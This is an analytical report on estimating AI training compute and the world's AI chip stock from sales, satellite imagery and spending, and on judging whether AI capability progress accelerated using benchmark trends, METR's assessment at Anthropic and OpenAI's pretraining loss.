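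The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers count training operations or estimate them from hardware use, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30%. That is far more precise than even a Confident estimate from outside, but it should be easy for a company that knows its own model size and chip-hours. The legal total can be larger than Epoch AI's because the Act's recitals include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A model that an outsider puts slightly below 10^25 operations may therefore be above that threshold in law.

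Disclosure laws make little information about training compute public. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the list doesn't have to include each model's compute. The technical documentation that does include it goes to the authorities on request. California's law likewise requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not to state training compute.

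Even a complete EU list would only roughly match the number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers just as risky, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning point out that the rules don't cover models available only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones. Still, if a model is on the list, a nowcaster would have a reason to discard the part of a Speculative interval below the threshold. For GPT-4, that would remove everything from 7×10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

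## How is the total compute in use estimated?

To estimate the total compute in use, analysts have to follow chips from the seller to the data centre, using different evidence at different stages.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | The seller's quarterly revenue | The number of chips of each type |
| Delivery | The buyer's capital spending, some trade data | Chips waiting in storage |
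| Installation | Buildings, generators and cooling equipment | What is in the racks |
| Power-up | Moving fans, water vapour, a few companies' power figures | How many racks are full |
| Use | Accounts and occasional company statements | The division between training, experiments and serving |

### From sales to chips

Most estimates of the world total start from sales. For each type of chip and each quarter,

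H100-equivalents sold = (revenue ÷ price per chip) × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100).

Adding these up and subtracting retired chips gives the stock. In its data on chip owners, Epoch AI compares chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, although it has used 16-bit speed elsewhere.

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. That revenue was $111 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch AI divides it among chip types using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, then applies a range of prices to each type, such as $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200 in 2025.

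Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, the AI chips it designs) are harder to count because Google doesn't publish how many it has. But it buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its AI revenue. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, and their computing power doubled.

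Broadcom's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many TPUs it sold to Google in one quarter. In the fiscal quarter that ended on 2 August, the company's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion, of which 73%, or $12.2 billion, came from custom processors, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026). Those processors included chips other than TPUs, such as OpenAI's first. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, which would put TPU sales for the quarter at $9.5 billion. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 for TPU v7, the main model shipped that quarter, this comes to about 790,000 chips.

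That is closer to You's figure than such rough inputs justify. Nobody outside the two companies knows the price, so Epoch AI builds it up from an estimated production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and an assumed profit margin for Broadcom of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the low margin and about $14,300 at the high one. One semiconductor research firm put the price at only $8,000. With sales of $9.5 billion and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the results are:

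| Price per TPU v7 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 (research firm) | 1.19 million | 3.0 million |
| $9,800 (Epoch AI, low) | 970,000 | 2.4 million |
| $12,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 790,000 | 2.0 million |
| $14,700 (Epoch AI, high) | 650,000 | 1.6 million |

The estimate also depends on the TPU share of custom-chip revenue. Anthropic now buys large numbers of TPUs and, according to Toyo Keizai, has overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer. If TPUs brought in 90% of the custom-chip revenue, that would be about 910,000 chips at the median price.

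Finally, the result depends on which TPUs Broadcom shipped. You's figures imply that the average TPU was equal to about 2.1 H100s in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third. With the second quarter's mix, 800,000 chips would have been only 1.65 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI ran into the same problem in January 2026, when experts told it that Google switches to new TPU models faster than Epoch had assumed. According to its changelog, the correction raised Epoch's estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

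The total leaves out some chips and includes others that may no longer run. Epoch AI covers six chip designers and thinks the others, such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, although it expects a chip to last only three to six years. Including retired chips makes little difference while sales grow so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If it also tripled in each of the two years before, chips sold before 2023 made up less than 4% of the total at the end of 2025.

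Published totals can rise through revision as well as through sales. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's first total as just over 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. The January total probably lacked sales from the last quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI also revised its TPU and Amazon estimates in between, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure growth.

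The later figure gives a rough estimate for late 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million H100-equivalents sold and 16 million running, with a one-quarter lag between sale and use, imply that about 4 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies had sold about 39 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If the one-quarter lag still holds, about that many will be running at the end of December. This extrapolation implies that the stock grew 2.45-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6.

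### From buildings to chips

Analysts can also estimate compute from data centres. They identify the buildings in satellite images, estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and use that to gauge how much power the computers can draw. They can then convert power into computing capacity if they know which chips are inside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the compute in use at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones, and Epoch AI leaves out the northern one because its cooling looks too weak for AI work. Seven high-resolution images show the buildings in the other two zones at different stages.

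| Date | Change | Computing equipment power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 operating | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 operating | 351 MW | 141,000 |

A finished building can still be empty, so the analysts look for signs of activity. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

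Official documents can fill gaps between images. A local government announced in September that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, and arrived at the December date by allowing three more months to install the servers.

Because the images don't show how full the racks are, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding district. Assuming full racks would raise the current estimate from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei's racks are emptier than the district's average, the estimate is too high.

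Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The percentage will go out of date quickly. Horinger's Building 2 alone would raise it to about 9% if Colossus 2 stayed the same size.

Converting power into compute is risky without knowing which chips are in use, because newer chips do much more computation with the same electricity. Dividing Epoch AI's power figures by its compute estimates gives very different ratios.

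| Fleet or site | Power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.1 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 1.1 GW | 700,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 0.17 GW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power capacity over several years. An analyst who applied OpenAI's 2023 ratio of compute to power to its 2025 capacity of 1.9 gigawatts would have estimated fewer than a million H100-equivalents, 44% below Epoch AI's figure. At Horinger, an analyst who assumed that Huawei used the same chips as OpenAI would make the opposite error and nearly double the estimate.

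These estimates are rough even when the chip type is correct. Epoch AI's 80% interval for a site generally extends a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate, which for Horinger would be 54,000 to 122,000. Site counts also miss ordinary data centres with a few racks of AI chips, so the sum of all known AI sites is a lower bound on the world total.

### From spending to chips

Chip sales and data centers show how much compute exists, but not which developer uses it. Developers that rent chips pay as they use them, so their compute bills are better evidence of use.

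Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Converting this spending into a number of chips requires a price per H100-equivalent, and OpenAI's spending provides one reference point. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so it spent about $17 billion in 2025. If its fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over that year, it averaged about 900,000. The price would therefore have been a little over $2 per H100-equivalent per hour.

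At $2 an hour, $10 billion pays for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents running throughout a quarter. At $3 it pays for 1.5 million, and at $1.50 for 3 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in December 2025 was 1.19 million, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. If Anthropic's compute grew as fast as its compute spending, about fourfold a year, it would have reached about 2.8 million by the middle of the third quarter. The two results are compatible, but both are so uncertain that they would probably have been compatible anyway.

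Once a company starts buying hardware, dividing its spending by an hourly rental price would overstate the compute in use during the quarter. If Anthropic pays for the TPUs it gets from Broadcom, for example, part of its spending is for chips that will work for years, and some of those chips may not be running yet.

Even for the largest cloud companies, the same spending total could correspond to very different numbers of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, but some of that goes to data centre leases, power contracts and maintenance. The cost of computing power also varies between sites. Epoch AI's figures imply about $50,000 per H100-equivalent for New Carlisle and $79,000 for Horinger, including buildings.

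Before Anthropic's stock market listing, Epoch AI had to rely on a press report that the company projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025. These figures imply costs of about $9.7 billion before depreciation, and Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from other expenses. Listed companies in the United States normally report the cost of serving customers separately from research and development. They also disclose large purchase commitments, which would show how much capacity Anthropic has reserved for later years.

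Some listed companies disclose more. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI only had to subtract about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres, which left about 110,000 AI chips sold. This figure is much firmer than any of the TPU estimates, and it required no assumption about the price of an AI chip.

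### Where the estimates overlap

Companies have occasionally announced a number after Epoch AI had estimated it, or in time for a comparison.

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
| Amazon Trainium2, to early 2026 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 |

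The estimate for the H100 and H200 closely matches Nvidia's disclosed number partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit. When Epoch fixed a programming error in January 2026, its estimate rose above the disclosed number, so it raised its price assumptions slightly to bring the estimate back down. This is a sensible use of the disclosure, but it means the match no longer tests the method. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, is the better test, and Epoch's estimate for it was 15% too low. Because Blackwell chips are much faster, this undercount affects the estimate of total computing power more than the small overcount of older chips does.

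The Trainium2 error is the largest, and it came from scaling up a site estimate. Epoch AI estimates that two large data centres Amazon built for Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to judge what share of all Trainium2 chips these sites held. Its revised calculation assumes that the sites hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Multiplying the midpoints gives the sites 58% of the total, but Amazon's figure implies about 74%. The satellite work may therefore have been accurate, and most of the error may have come from the guess about chips elsewhere.

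Two pieces of evidence suggested that the original estimate was too high. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) quotes Amazon's cloud chief saying in late 2025 that the company had deployed more than a million Trainium chips of all kinds. This was a lower bound, but he would probably have given a higher one if the number had been well above two million. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used the supply of a scarce packaging process to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding Epoch AI's rough figure of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million.

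Forecasts like Morgan Stanley's rely on data about the components that go into a chip. Epoch AI now keeps its own estimates of the silicon wafers, packaging and memory that the main chip designers use. These estimates can reveal changes in chip supply earlier than sales figures do, since manufacturers need the components before they can ship chips. They also show when a sales estimate would require more wafers or memory than the industry could have supplied.

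Amazon's disclosure wasn't perfectly clear either. The company said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running, and it published the number five weeks after the end of the year. For these reasons, Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. A slide from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could have caused a much larger error. It showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but the figure was a count of the pieces of silicon, and each chip has two. Anyone who read it as the number of chips would have doubled the true count.

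### Chips counted twice, or not at all

The same TPU can appear in Broadcom's revenue, Google's capital spending and Anthropic's cloud bill, so adding the three would count it three times. Adding the compute that companies own to the compute that companies use also counts chips more than once. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Nvidia rents back some of the chips it has sold. It is safest to count every chip at the same stage, usually the first sale, and to treat ownership and use as two ways of dividing the same total.

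Smuggling mostly affects where the chips are, because Nvidia's revenue includes a chip whether it ends up in Malaysia or China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers a gap this large consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. At $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 65,000 to 90,000 chips. That is a small part of the world total but comparable to the whole Horinger site.

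Other routes into China would add to this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the true volume, because it covers only six months of government records and only the chips named in them. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US export rules generally permit. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimates, so an estimate of the chips in China will understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

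Chips that never appear in detailed accounts are a bigger problem for the world total. Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip sales, and analysts disagree widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI uses 800,000, equal to about 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is narrow because Epoch assumes that the private analysts are roughly right. If the department's number covered all of Huawei's chips, the true value would be far below this interval.

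The delay between selling a chip and running it is also uncertain. If it were two quarters instead of one, about 13 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025, not 16 million. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) gives a reason to think the delay may have grown. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship significantly more chips but sometimes wondered whether customers would be able to deploy them. He told analysts that the company's forecast accounted for the availability of data centre sites.

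Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025 apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't judge it operational until May 2026, almost 15 months later. Huawei may not have bought the chips until near the end of that period, so the delay doesn't directly measure how long chips sit in storage. But an analyst who counts a data centre as in use as soon as its walls and roof are up could be more than a year early.

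### What the unit leaves out

H100-equivalents compare only how fast chips do arithmetic, which often isn't what limits a chip during inference (running a finished model to answer requests). For example, an AI agent may have to keep hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier work in memory while it produces its next step, so the chip needs enough memory to hold them and must be able to read them quickly.

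*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic.

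Estimated growth in total compute depends on the unit used. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity of the same chips grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by peak 8-bit speed, but 4.6-fold when measured by how many agents they could serve. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 50% of the world's peak 8-bit speed but 73% of its estimated capacity for agents, so they could serve about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak speed as other chips.

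Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, but it reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. The index itself may also be wrong. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would stay the same if every chip fell short by half, but if only Blackwell chips did, it could be as low as 2.9-fold, not much more than the growth in arithmetic capacity.

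Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's move from GB300 to Vera Rubin, its next chip, should bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip, compared with an eightfold gain from H200 to GB300.

Peak arithmetic and the inference index measure what the world's chips could do, not how much work they actually did. Peak arithmetic, adjusted for utilisation, is still the better measure for estimating how much training the chips could support. The inference index is better for estimating how many AI agents could be at work, despite its large error on Kimi K3.

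### Training, experiments and serving

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers it tracks add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used in December 2025, less than 40% of the 16 million it thinks were running. The five are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (about 1 million) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (about 615,000). The remaining chips went to other cloud customers, smaller AI companies and the cloud companies' own products, and there is no good public estimate of how their owners divided them between training and serving.

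The best evidence on how compute is split between research and development and serving users comes from OpenAI. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Spending estimates also suggest a roughly equal split. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research compute in 2025, a little more than half of the roughly $17 billion in compute spending that OpenAI's 2026 plans imply for 2025.

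Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training runs of released models, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. A rough calculation for 2025 is consistent with this. If half of OpenAI's average fleet of 900,000 H100-equivalents worked on research at 40% utilisation, it could have done about 5.6×10^27 FLOP over the year. A training run as large as GPT-4.5's would have used less than 5% of that. Counting only final runs would therefore miss nearly all the compute used to develop new models.

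These shares can change within months because most of the chips can do either job. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute if demand for AI agents keeps growing faster than the capacity to run them. Developers would then have to raise prices, run their models more efficiently, or move chips from research to serving. OpenAI's equal split in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how it divides its chips now, and even weaker evidence of the split at a company like Anthropic, whose customer base and spending have grown faster.

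## What do unreleased models hide, and how soon does a change of pace show?

Every correction for old data depends on a growth rate, so a nowcaster needs to know whether that rate has changed since the last measurement. Public data are slow to show such a change. A speed-up may begin in models that only their developers can use, and even after release, a lasting speed-up is hard to tell from a couple of unusually good models until more models come out.

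### The speed-up in public data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics tests and one from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

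A curve that is free to bend can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. They fitted each curve to the oldest models, predicted the scores of models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated. They chose the curve with the lowest average error. For the ECI, the first predictions used data up to June 2024.

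On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't reliably show the current rate.

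WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace. The other three measures overlap, because the ECI includes METR's time horizon and mathematics tests such as FrontierMath. They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. A speed-up in three out of four measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it sounds.

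Later data on public models are consistent with this. Epoch AI found that the public frontier has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 ECI points a year, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The latest record-setting model on that trend line is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The public frontier had therefore sped up once, in 2024, and showed no clear second change of pace by summer 2026.

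### Where to put the break

On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to mark a new speed-up in April 2026. The size of the speed-up depended on where the old trend ended. Later progress was 1.86 times as fast as before with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.28 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later.

Both answers come from the same data, and they differ widely because few models follow either break. With the break after Opus 4.6, the new rate depends almost entirely on two models released 61 days apart. If the gap between their scores is wrong by 2.5 points, about half the width of a typical interval for a leading model, the yearly rate changes by 15 points, nearly as much as the entire old rate of 15.7 points a year. With the break after Opus 4.5, the same error changes the rate by only about 7 points.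 An analyst who tries several break points and reports the most striking one will also exaggerate the speed-up on average, even if every score is unbiased.

METR's time horizons were no clearer that spring. Lee warned that the apparent acceleration after Opus 4.6's record of 12 hours might be a statistical artifact, and quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The old trend supports Lee's caution. At one doubling every 131 days, December's record of 5.9 hours would have grown to about 7.9 hours by the day Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model.

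### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute and training efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

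On the AECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 in the documentation for a recent Haiku model, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. That increase is small compared with the width of the interval. The internal models were more useful for ruling out a one-time jump at Mythos without a lasting change of pace.

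A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. For a nowcast, the choice between 1.63 and 1.9 hardly matters at first, because if the old rate was about 15 points a year, the two slopes differ by only 2 points after six months. The choice matters more for explaining the speed-up, because a jump could come from one larger model, while a steeper slope suggests that research had become faster.

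METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, though it believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. On this view, each company sped up once, and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

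The public ECI scores fit this account reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Fable 5 in June 2026. The speedup at Anthropic was therefore visible without internal data, although this calculation is fragile too. Anthropic's next large model, Opus 5, came out in late July and scored no higher than Fable 5, and extending the period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.5.

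METR partly allows for this explanation. It says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and its reasons include the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

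Revenue can give the same false impression of acceleration as a change of leader. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth approaches tenfold a year, even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

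Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning beyond the AECI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

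Some of the public evidence is hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5, their estimate was about six times. If both the twelvefold and the twofold figures are right, most of the extra output didn't lead to faster progress in capabilities. Employees may also have overestimated their gains, so a survey like this is a poor substitute for scores.

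### How far ahead the unreleased models are

In early April 2026, METR's longest time horizon was 12 hours, for the public model Opus 4.6. Its figure for Mythos, which only Anthropic and its partners could use, was at least 16 hours. At METR's usual pace, growing from 12 to 16 hours takes about 54 days, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so the two central figures don't suggest a change of pace. The real gap may have been larger, because METR's tasks couldn't measure much beyond 16 hours. There may also have been no gap, because the intervals around the two estimates overlap almost completely.

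On the AECI, some of the later internal models seem to have a short lead over public ones. In METR's data, two internal models have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 AECI points a year, but about six weeks at half that pace, so the length of a lead in time depends on the growth rate we are trying to estimate.

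Differences between versions also leave out the time a finished model spends inside a company before its release. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which Anthropic's engineers used an internal research model roughly comparable to Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, Anthropic published Opus 5.5's documentation in late September, so its staff probably had that level of capability at least a month before the public did.

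Judgements about risk took longer to reach the public. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But by the time outsiders learned of the possible crossing, almost four months after 15 July, Anthropic had trained further models.

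### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks aren't the only way to follow progress inside a company. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Perplexity is e^loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if guessing coin tosses.

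In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
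| The OpenAI model that began solving major open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Microsoft's figure places MAI-2 Base close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is comparable because, as thezvi reports, Microsoft used OpenAI's test text with permission and breaks text into the same tokens.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unnamed internal model that OpenAI also showed, so the break doesn't depend on it.

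The sevenfold figure divides a fast decline by a very slow one, so a small error in the slow one changes the result a lot. If the earlier decline had been 0.03 a year, the same recent data would give a fivefold speed-up. The earlier decline was also uneven. Most of it came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

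Those three years show that loss can miss large gains in capabilities. Between the two models, METR's time horizon grew from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that progress came after pretraining, especially from training models to reason before they answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower the loss. When growth in the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024, OpenAI's loss would not have shown it. Likewise, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 is evidence about pretraining and doesn't show that progress in capabilities sped up sevenfold.

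OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that this should be the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up this backlog of research, but if AI is now finding many of the improvements, the fall should continue.

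The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though thezvi doubts it. The small sample affects the trend less than any single value, because every model predicts the same text, and a passage that is hard for one tends to be hard for all. A more serious limit is that the text is all code from one company. OpenAI says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on other kinds of text.

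A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison. From GPT-4o onwards, its models have used a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If the new tokens were 10% longer and OpenAI didn't correct for it, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 1.0 instead of 0.91. This would have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the later speed-up, but it can't explain the fall in 2026. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem.

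On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he notes that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The levels of the two companies' curves aren't comparable unless both companies measure loss on the same text and adjust for their different tokens.

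### Do benchmark trends overstate real progress?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks all such trends mislead. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares them with records of what AI agents accomplish inside the companies that make them. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons predicted from the ECI are about six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

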